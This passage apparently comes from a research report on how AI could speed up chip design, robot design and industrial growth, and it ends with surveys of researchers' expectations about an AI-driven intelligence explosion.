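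Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in chips that its AI business depends on, so they are clearly usable. But this doesn't show that the best alternative would have done worse. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders, and Google had not released all the data and code. AlphaChip may have an advantage on Google's own designs, where its training is most relevant, but the public evidence is against a large general advantage.

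The outcome matters less for the speed of the design cycle than one might expect. On one large processor, AlphaChip took 64 hours, simulated annealing took 11 hours, and a commercial program from Cadence took 20 minutes. The human experts took less than 12 hours for each design, while Google's comparison gave "weeks or months" for human work. Engineers on a real product, though, probably have to revise their layouts many times. Placing blocks was already fast, so speeding it up can't shorten a years-long design process by much.

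### Processors designed by AI agents

Language-model agents can cover more of the chip design process. An earlier system, built by a Chinese group in 2023, worked out a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using a language model. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* reports that this took about five hours, compared with an estimated 5,000 for a human team. The group had the processor manufactured, and it performed about as well as Intel's i486SX, a chip from 1991.

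In 2025, agents could already take on several steps of chip design, often with help. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an agent break two simple processors into parts, then write and test each part. Engineers guided the agent, especially in debugging and synthesis. In *ASIC-Agent*, Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025) assigned separate agents to logic, verification, layout and fitting the result into a standard chip template.

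The most complete demonstration is Design Conductor, by the company Verkor. In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported that it had turned a 219-word description into the finished layout of a small processor in 12 hours, without human help.

Design Conductor wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote each part of the processor along with tests for it. To check the whole processor, it ran programs on a simulated version and compared every result with those from Spike, an existing simulator of the same instruction set. In one case, a wrong value appeared in the processor's memory. The agent traced this to instructions that should have been cancelled after a jump to another part of the program, and fixed the fault. Finally, it produced layouts, read the timing reports and revised the logic to make the processor faster.

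People gave the agent a description that specified a five-stage design handling one instruction at a time and set numerical targets for speed. They also gave it manuals, the Spike simulator and free layout software. Without the target for average clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

The design runs at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz requested, and Verkor compares its performance to an Intel Celeron from 2011. Its layout covers about 0.005 square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100, a large AI chip, covers 814, about 160,000 times as much. Much of a large chip consists of repeated parts, so this ratio overstates how much harder the H100 is to design. Nobody has made the processor. Verkor designed it for ASAP7, a set of design rules for university research that no factory uses.

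Krishna and colleagues describe several mistakes the agent made. The language models sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. When the processor was too slow, the agent began a major redesign before looking for simpler causes. Timing reports from the layout tools exposed these errors, but this took time and computing. Verkor still thinks that experienced architects will have to guide such systems.

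Later in 2026, agents took on more ambitious designs. *CHIA* (2026) cites a second Verkor report, from May, on an agent that designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. Accelerators run AI models, so designing one is closer to the chip-design loop than designing a small general-purpose processor. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), agents improve an out-of-order processor, which rearranges instructions to avoid waiting and is much harder to get right. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) tests agents' processors on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. This lets an agent test a design in hardware without having a new chip made, though an FPGA runs more slowly than a chip made for the purpose.

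Established firms are adding agents too. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists design and verification products from Cadence and Siemens. Google's AlphaEvolve has also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU. AI helps in all these cases, but nobody has published a comparison of how long similar teams take to finish a commercial chip with and without it.

### Companies founded to close the loop

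Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to make AI and chips improve each other. At its launch in December 2025, the company promised to speed up "every stage of the semiconductor design process" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Less than two months later, it announced $300 million in new funding at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Nvidia's investment arm (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026).

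According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, Ricursive first wants to automate only part of chip design, from synthesis to the final checks before tape-out. That work begins after engineers have finished the architecture and logic and verified the logic. If verification takes over half of the spending, most of the cost falls outside the part Ricursive wants to automate first.

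In October 2026 the founders said that their system lays out a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into dozens of blocks. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that this produces unusual wavy layouts, which the company will describe in detail later. Goldie argued that if designing a chip took a week, companies could afford specialized chips for uses that are too small to justify them today. This seems right about design costs, but each new chip would still need its own manufacturing and testing.

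Ricursive has released Ripple-65B, a general version of the language model in its chip-design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports the model's scores on programming tests but gives no figures for chips. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* counts three young companies with similar aims and valuations in the billions. Their funding shows that investors take the loop between AI and chip design seriously, but none of them had shipped a product as of early 2026.

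### How long a hardware round takes

The table gives rough times for three kinds of hardware improvement. The design times come from Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, and Krishna and colleagues give the same range for the most advanced chips. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to emphasise how slow design is.

| Improvement | Approximate time |
|---|---|
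| New chip design, older manufacturing process | 12–24 months |
| New chip design, most advanced process | 18–36 months |
| New manufacturing process | 2–3 years between generations |
| New chip factory | 3–4 years |

The process figure reflects TSMC's record of starting mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, 5 in 2020, 3 at the end of 2022 and 2 in late 2025. A recent example for factories is TSMC's first plant in Arizona, where construction started in 2021 and mass production in late 2024.

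Google's chips give some idea of the delay between tape-out and use. AlphaChip's layouts for the v5e went to the factory in August 2020, and Google announced the chip three years later. The v5p took 27 months and Trillium 19. These figures are upper limits, because Google may have used the chips internally before announcing them. The fall from 36 months to 19 may reflect business decisions as much as faster engineering.

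With invented but plausible numbers, we can estimate how much AI design could speed up a round. Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months, manufacturing and testing it take 9, and training a new AI model on it takes 3, so the round takes three years. If AI reduces design to a week, the round takes just over a year and is about three times as fast. Designing the chip instantly would save only one more week, because the other steps would still take a year.

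Verkor's own, less extreme forecast is that agents will let expert teams finish the most complex designs in 3–6 months. In this example, a round would then take 15–18 months, about half as long as before. That would be a major change for the chip industry, but faster design could halve the time only once. To keep shortening the rounds, AI would also have to speed up manufacturing, testing and training.

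The savings from automating chip design are similarly limited. Sequoia estimates that designing a 3-nanometre chip costs $600–650 million, of which 50–70% pays for human labour. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the design would still cost roughly $180–325 million.

Forethought thinks better chips could add about six factors of ten, but only about two of these are possible with the present kind of technology. The other four require new kinds of hardware. A better design for an existing factory can arrive fairly soon, but most of the possible improvement depends on the slower steps.

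### Searching for a robot's body and controller together

In robot design, unlike chip layout, the body has to suit the controller, the program that moves it, and the controller has to suit the body. If a search gives a walking robot longer legs but keeps the old controller, the robot will probably fall over, and the search will reject legs that might have worked well with a different way of walking.

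One solution is to train a new controller for every body. This tests each design fairly, but 1,000 bodies at an hour of training each would take 1,000 computer-hours. Another is to change bodies and controllers together at random and keep the combinations that work. A third is to use a simulator that calculates how a small change to each part would affect the result, so the search can improve all parts at once instead of trying random changes.

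In a well-known experiment published in *Nature* in 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a program to design robots made of bars, motors and simulated nerve cells. The program began with 200 empty designs, added or changed parts at random, and made more copies of the designs that moved further. After hundreds of rounds, some robots could crawl. A 3D printer then made the plastic bodies, and people inserted the motors and connected the wires.

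The researchers built three of these robots. One travelled almost exactly as far as it had in the simulation, after allowing for its smaller size. The other two travelled less than half the simulated distance because their limbs slipped on the floor.

*Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews et al., 2023) describes a program that starts with a random block-like body and repeatedly calculates how to adjust its shape and the position of its muscles. After ten designs and 26 seconds on an ordinary computer, the program produced a robot that walked on three legs, although nobody had specified legs. Earlier searches for robots that also worked in reality took days on a supercomputer.

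The team then printed a mould, filled it with silicone rubber, let the rubber harden and pumped air in and out of the body to make it walk. These steps take hours, so cutting the program's time from 26 seconds to 3 would barely have changed when the physical robot was ready.

Text2Robot, from a group at Duke University in 2024, turns a written description into a design for a printable walking robot within a day. One AI system generates a body shape, and a search adjusts the body and trains a controller for it, allowing for the size of real motors and electronics. People still chose the electronic parts and assembled the robot.

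### Cell clusters that assemble copies

Sam Kriegman and colleagues (2021) applied AI design to a system that makes copies of itself. They used frog embryo cells, which form small clusters that swim around a dish. When the researchers added loose cells, the clusters pushed some of them into piles, and large enough piles grew into new swimming clusters.

Round clusters usually stopped copying themselves after about one generation, because their offspring were too small to build large enough piles. So the researchers used a supercomputer to search for better shapes in simulation. The search led them to a C shape, which works a little like a snow plough. When they shaped real clusters this way, the copying continued for up to four generations.

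In this case, the AI-designed C shape did improve self-copying, but the C-shaped parents produced round offspring, so the improvement was not passed on. The clusters also did no design work, and the researchers had to keep supplying fresh cells. In the kind of loop that could lead to an industrial explosion, robots would have to copy the improved design and make or obtain their own parts.

### Language models that write robots' rewards

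Many robots learn to move by reinforcement learning, which requires someone to write a formula that rewards the right movements. This formula is hard to write well. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed may learn to throw itself forward and fall.

Eureka (2023), by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to write reward formulas for training simulated robots. GPT-4 read the program for a simulated robot and wrote several formulas. The system trained a controller with each one, and GPT-4 used the results to write improved formulas for the next round. Eureka's formulas beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

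These results came from simulation, with robots and measures of success that people had chosen. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up, also had a language model choose how much to vary friction, weight and other conditions during training. A real four-legged robot then walked on top of a yoga ball without any further training. RoboMoRe (2025) connects this work to the earlier searches by having a language model propose changes to the robot's body as well as its reward, but it tests those changes in simulation.

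The table compares what each system chose with what people supplied.

| System | Chosen automatically | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack | Body and controller | Types of parts, motors, wiring and the goal of moving far |
| Matthews and colleagues | Body shape and muscle positions | Rubber, air pump, casting and the goal of walking |
| Kriegman and colleagues | Shape of the parent cluster | Frog cells, shaping by hand and the goal of more copies |
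| Eureka and DrEureka | Reward, and in DrEureka the training conditions | Robot, simulator and the task |

No robot in the table helped to design or build a better robot. AI did not choose any of the goals, and people handled the materials and at least part of the assembly in every physical test.

### Why designs fail outside the simulator

Simulators leave out real-world details such as uneven floors, rubber that stretches differently as it ages, motors that respond late and sensors that give slightly wrong readings. Contact is especially hard to simulate, because a small error in friction can determine whether a foot grips or slips. Two of Lipson and Pollack's three robots had this problem.

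Simulator errors matter more when a program searches through many designs. A design can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it, and picking the highest score favors both. Suppose a program tests 1,000 robots whose true speeds typically differ from the average by 10%, while the simulator's errors are typically 30%. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the top-scoring robot will appear about twice as fast as the average robot but will really be only about 10% faster, because most of its apparent lead is error.

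If the simulator's errors fall to 10%, the winner will appear only about 46% faster but will really be 23% faster. A more accurate simulator can therefore help more than a longer search. Training under varied conditions, as DrEureka does, can also help, because a robot that has to walk on both slippery and rough simulated floors can't rely on one exact value for friction. The robot may lose some speed, and the variation helps only if it includes the conditions the robot will meet in the real world.

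Digital chips suffer less from this problem, because factories supply detailed measurements of how their circuits behave and designers leave safety margins. This is one reason an agent like Design Conductor can get so far using only simulation. But if verification misses a bug, a chip company may have to repeat the tape-out and wait months, whereas a failed rubber robot wastes a few hours.

Physical steps now limit how quickly both chips and robots can be developed. If building and testing a robot takes a day, then 100 rounds of redesign take about 100 days, whether the computer needs 26 seconds or an hour for each design. A laboratory could build 100 different robots at once, but their designs would all be based on the same knowledge, and the next round would still have to wait for their results. AI could still speed this up a great deal by making simulators accurate enough that engineers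 need only a few physical rounds, or by automating the building and testing.

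## Estimates of how fast robots could build more robots

If robots could build factories and more robots, they could take over the physical steps that now slow hardware development. Nobody has built a system that does this, so estimates of its speed come from industrial accounts, the cost of robots and the growth of ordinary factories.

### A factory that makes its own parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine, surrounded by spare parts, that could assemble anything it had instructions for. Given instructions for itself, it would build a copy and then copy the instructions, so the new machine could do the same.

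Von Neumann assumed a supply of ready-made parts, but a real factory has to make or obtain them. In 1980 a NASA study team sketched a factory for the Moon that would start as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes and build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. The team wanted the factory to make nearly all its own parts and import from Earth only those that were hardest to make, such as computer chips.

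Even a small share of imported parts can stop exponential growth. Suppose each factory on the Moon weighs 100 tonnes and copies itself once a year, making 95% of the copy by weight and importing the other 5 tonnes from Earth. Starting from one factory, imports would rise from 5 tonnes in the first year to 2,560 tonnes in the tenth, when 512 factories copy themselves. If rockets can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, the Moon can gain at most ten factories a year, however many it already has.

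On Earth, mines, steelworks, machine shops and robot factories could supply one another, as they do now. No single factory would have to copy itself, as long as all of them together made everything they used.

### From better-managed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. For example, an AI could watch a job through a worker's phone camera and give advice, while also planning the work of the whole factory. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, from three rough factors:

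- Workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average.
- Firms would become about three times as productive, because the best firms are that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers would about double, as people who had lost office jobs to AI moved into physical work.

Tenfold seems too high. The first two factors overlap, since the best firms are ahead partly because they have better workers. Ten times as much labour also can't make ten times as much steel without more furnaces. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller estimate of the gain from better management in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI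 could remove only about a third of the differences between plants.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, so the number of robots can grow without more human workers. Forethought used two methods to estimate, tentatively, that the first doubling would take about a year.

The first method compares what manufacturers own with what they produce each year. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Forethought expects that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

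The second method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at the pace of a good worker might replace six average ones and earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar result, and adds that the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings could fund, because such high returns would attract outside investors.

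But a robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to recover their cost much sooner. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace the human office work involved in making robots. It gives this method less weight. The method also uses today's wages, which would probably fall as robots added to the supply of labour.

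Both methods assume that AI can already do all cognitive work and control a robot as well as people control their bodies. Their estimates are also less precise than "one year" suggests. Forethought's appendix concludes that the first doubling times would be "a few years".

### Doubling times of days or weeks

Growth would speed up if robots became easier to make. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate. To estimate how soon this would happen, it uses experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. Costs halve after about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, after one to ten in the chemical industry, and after only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. Forethought thinks one to five doublings is likely for robots.

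If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings of the robot population would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. This is singular growth, so the pattern would have to break down at some point. The doubling time would fall to a week after about 17 doublings, when there would be about 130,000 times as many robots as at the start.

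Forethought uses biology to estimate a lower limit on doubling times. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a model for an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. The third stage of the explosion is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things with great precision. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area per gram and so can absorb materials more quickly. Forethought concludes that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

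The comparison shows that matter can reproduce this fast, but a fruit fly starts with food that other organisms have made, whereas industry has to refine metal from ore. Forethought's other check is also weak. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, about a billion times as many as the humanoids built so far. Extending the experience curves to that number gives a final doubling time of a few days with cautious assumptions, a few hours with moderate ones and less than a second with the most aggressive. No factory could double in a second, so at least the steepest curve can't hold over such a large range.

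Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the software loop has accelerated, and to run more slowly at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but robot technology seems to take between one and four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained it, but needs years to manufacture millions of robots.

### A growth rate from input-output tables

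*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates in more detail how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

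The simplest case has only one industry, which makes machines that make more machines. Suppose each machine produces one machine's worth of goods a year, and production uses up half of those goods as inputs. The other half can become new machines, so the number of machines grows at a rate of at most 50% a year. At that rate, if new machines start work immediately, the number doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2/0.5).

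Machines also wear out, and people consume some of what an economy makes. The growth rate is then:

g = s × ((1 − a)/k − δ)

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up, and *s* is the share of the remaining output that goes into new capital. The capital needed to produce one unit of output a year is *k*, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table uses made-up values for wear and consumption.

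| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output goes on inputs | 50% | 1.4 years |
| A tenth of the machines also wear out each year | 40% | 1.7 years |
| People also consume half of what remains | 20% | 3.5 years |

A real economy needs many products, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate growth in this case, by finding the largest growth factor at which the output of every product is enough to supply the next round of production (*Von Neumann's growth model*, 2012).

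It also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. In Binder's calculation, construction rises from about 5% of American output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, because most of the work goes into the buildings, metal and machines that a growing economy needs. The table gives his results as doubling times, and each row adds to the one above. "Round the clock" still allows for maintenance and other unavoidable stops.

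| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's main result, a doubling about every year, therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and later, and this roughly halves the growth rate. In his article, Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks countries and companies would reinvest more than that, because any that didn't would soon fall behind their rivals.

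The calculation assumes that AI can do all cognitive work and, through robots, all physical work. Binder assumes that a robot body would cost $30,000 and replace about four full-time workers. For computing power, he uses an estimate of what is needed to match a human brain, and the plausible values span a factor of 10,000. In his tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with round-the-clock operation. The cost of AI labour therefore matters, although Binder writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

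Apart from automation, the calculation keeps the production methods of 2017. Binder also estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if producers chose methods that suit robots. Factories without people need no offices, for example. Equipment that lasts 30 years is also a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, so cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would speed up growth. Old methods could also help if robot labour were nearly free. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one. Binder warns that several of these gains are very uncertain, especially those from less durable equipment.

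Delays become more important as growth gets faster. In the one-industry example, suppose that new machines start work only after a delay of τ years. If growth without the delay would be μ, the actual rate *g* satisfies:

g = μe^(−gτ)

With a delay of one year, raising μ from 1 to 4 raises *g* only from 0.57 to 1.20. Making the machines four times as productive therefore cuts the doubling time only by about half, from 1.2 years to 7 months. As in the software loop, the time each round takes limits how much faster growth can get.

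In the series' most speculative part so far, Binder considers energy systems that engineers might develop over decades. A solar power system built from thin, short-lived panels might take about ten days to produce the energy needed to replace itself. He estimates that energy production could double in ten days to a month, after allowing for the factories that make the system. This supports Forethought's figure of "days or weeks" for energy, but robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could slow growth in the rest of the economy.

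### Starting from today's economy

Even with full automation, yearly doubling couldn't start at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder models how long the shift toward making machines would take. Machinery and metal production could double within months because these industries are small now. Electricity and other utilities would take longest, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand.

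He therefore uses utility output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If production runs around the clock, half of output is saved, and new equipment takes an average of half a year to start working, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. If later doublings took 20 months each, output after ten years would be about 16 times its starting level.

This is far below the thousandfold growth that would come from doubling every year for ten years. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out improvements in technology and any shift towards automation before AI can do everything. It could also be too high because the model starts with a mature automated economy, and investors may be slow to redirect their money.

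### How fast companies make robots now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how fast production could grow if people still ran the factories. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
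| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average is about three years, but no type of robot is a good example of it. Humanoid output is growing quickly from a very small base, and humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms do useful work in many factories, but their makers have produced them on a large scale for decades.

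Demand for robots would rise sharply if they could do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to see how fast factories might respond. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. American synthetic rubber production started near zero and grew 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry took four years. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. A similar rise would cut the doubling time for established types of robot to 10–16 months.

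Building new factories would cause the first delay. A company that spared no expense might build one in China in six to nine months, but would usually need two years or more in Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, roughly 40,000 people to build the factories, and 40,000–120,000 to run them. These numbers are large but not extraordinary for the car industry.

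The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If robot makers bought them all, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025.

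Reducer makers could expand much more easily than chip makers, since they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer output might grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a large jump in demand, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible.

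A reducer shortage would hardly show up in Binder's calculation, because his tables combine reducers with many other products. The same could be true of a chip shortage. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip factories take so long to build that they could hold back the whole economy. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more factories in advance. But he acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger industries. An automated economy, like the Moon factory, could run short of a part that makes up very little of its output.

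### Tenfold or a thousandfold in ten years

If production doubles every three years, it grows about tenfold in ten years, which would raise humanoid output from 16,000 a year to about 160,000. If it doubles every year, it grows about 1,000-fold, to about 16 million a year. If the present six-month doubling somehow lasted ten years, companies would be making about 17 billion humanoids a year, or about two for every person alive.

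The estimates measure different things, however. Epoch's figures are for robots made each year in an economy run by people, while Binder's cover all the physical output of an automated economy. The table shows which estimates depend on AI that can do all cognitive work.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Assumes AI can do all cognitive work? |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, 2022–2025 average | About 3 years | No |
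| Denain and Rivière, established robots after a jump in demand | 10–16 months | No, but robots must be able to do most manual jobs |
| Forethought, first robot factories | About 1 year | Yes |
| Binder, everything reinvested | About 1 year | Yes |
| Binder, first doubling of utilities from today's economy | About 4 years | Yes |
| Binder, production methods suited to robots | 4–8 months | Yes |
| Forethought, eventual speed | Days or weeks | Yes, and much better technology |

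The wartime figures suggest that factories could approach yearly doubling even with human managers, at least for a few years. But wartime governments took labour and materials from other industries, so the figures aren't evidence that a whole economy could grow that fast. In an automated economy, all the industries that supply robot makers would have to grow too.

### Whether materials and energy would run out

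Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder estimates that poorer ores of copper, iron and other metals would lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Manufacturers could also replace scarce metals, for instance by using aluminium instead of copper in many electrical products.

That covers only the first few doublings. Copper miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper. Binder expects an economy ten times as large to use ore with about 0.15%, which would take roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. At around 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large in a little over three years, so it would soon need enormous amounts of substitutes for copper.

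Energy is a more immediate problem. Building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate. Without counting delays and consumption, Binder estimates that an economy would double in 1.5 years if it ran on solar power and batteries, 1.4 years on nuclear power, and 0.9 years on fossil fuels.

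The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that this is not enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More storage would require more equipment, which would slow growth further unless factories could shut down at night. Energy probably wouldn't prevent rapid growth, but it makes one-year doubling harder than the main result implies.

### Permits, skilled hands and demand

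Governments could slow construction by refusing permits or requiring long reviews. In Binder's model, if new buildings became useful only after an average delay of two years, an economy that reinvested everything would still double in about 1.4 years. A ban would have a much larger effect than a delay. But Binder argues that a complete ban would fail because investors would move to a place that allowed robots, and the resulting wealth and military power would pressure everyone else. This is a reasonable argument that somebody would eventually allow an industrial explosion, but it includes no estimate of how long that would take.

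Vasco Grilo made a broader form of this criticism when he reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Input-output tables can't show how likely it is, because they list what factories need but not what investors, voters or governments would choose.

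The tables also can't show whether robots could do the work. Current robots struggle with many tasks that require skilled hands. Binder argues that the main problem has been control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees can weld and farm with a simple two-fingered hook. He thinks an AI able to do every job that can be done remotely would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate such machines.

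People operating remote-controlled arms have done skilled work with simple hardware, but they had spent their lives using their own hands. It is still uncertain whether an AI could learn the same skills from office work, recordings and simulation. Better hands could also worsen the parts shortage. Denain and Rivière estimate that if the industry adopted hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. They note that robots in warehouses and light manufacturing could often manage with simple grippers.

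Robots might be unable to do some tasks for years. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This estimate assumes that anyone can learn the remaining task. If that task took ten years to learn, production could run short of skilled workers much sooner.

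People might also not want so many goods. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that rival powers could keep building for an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for at least three doublings of useful consumer goods, provided that people who have lost their jobs can still afford them. Doubling output every year for ten years would need some other source of demand, such as weapons or very large projects.

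### Learning that slows with scale

If factories make robots at a constant rate, experience curves imply that each halving of the cost will take longer than the last, because it requires many more robots. Suppose that costs halve after every three doublings of the total number ever made, and that companies have made 100,000 so far. The first halving takes another 700,000 robots, the second 5.6 million and the third about 45 million. At a million robots a year, these would take about 8 months, 5.6 years and 45 years.

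If production keeps doubling, however, each halving takes about the same number of doublings, and learning doesn't slow down. Forethought's forecast of ever faster growth depends on this. But if a shortage of reducers, chips or electricity holds output steady, learning slows just when cheaper robots would help most. Forethought also warns that robots could follow a steep experience curve while some other necessary equipment improves more slowly and limits growth. Binder's yearly doubling avoids this problem because it requires no learning after full automation, though developing robots that can do all the work would require a great deal of learning.

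## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most surveys about AI cover when it will reach some level of ability. Very few cover how fast it would improve once it did its own research, and those are small. They are still useful because researchers can draw on unpublished experience and forecasters can weigh obstacles that the models leave out.

### A threefold speed-up before 2029

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked the most direct question in a pilot survey. They put it to eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and to ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events in general.

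The experts' median forecast was a 20% chance that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The superforecasters' median was 8%. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster, and saw improvements made after a model's main training as the most likely source of a speed-up.

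METR also asked how the answers would change if AI proved better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, which removed most of the disagreement. Success on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected it by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' 20% therefore seems to reflect doubt that AI will replace researchers in time, more than doubt that a threefold speed-up would follow.

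Because of the deadline, the answer could be no even if AI took over its own research in late 2028. If progress kept its 2018–2024 pace until the middle of that year, a yes would require four and a half years' worth of progress in the last six months, nine times the earlier pace.

The two groups also disagreed about the effects on the wider world. For every extreme event in the survey, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

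Only 18 people took part, and some seem to have understood the question differently, so these medians could easily have been higher or lower. METR calls the results "suggestive".

### Interviews at companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

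The interviewers asked how AI would change the rate of AI progress and whether it could feed back on itself. They then asked: "Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion. Do you expect this dynamic?" They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people.

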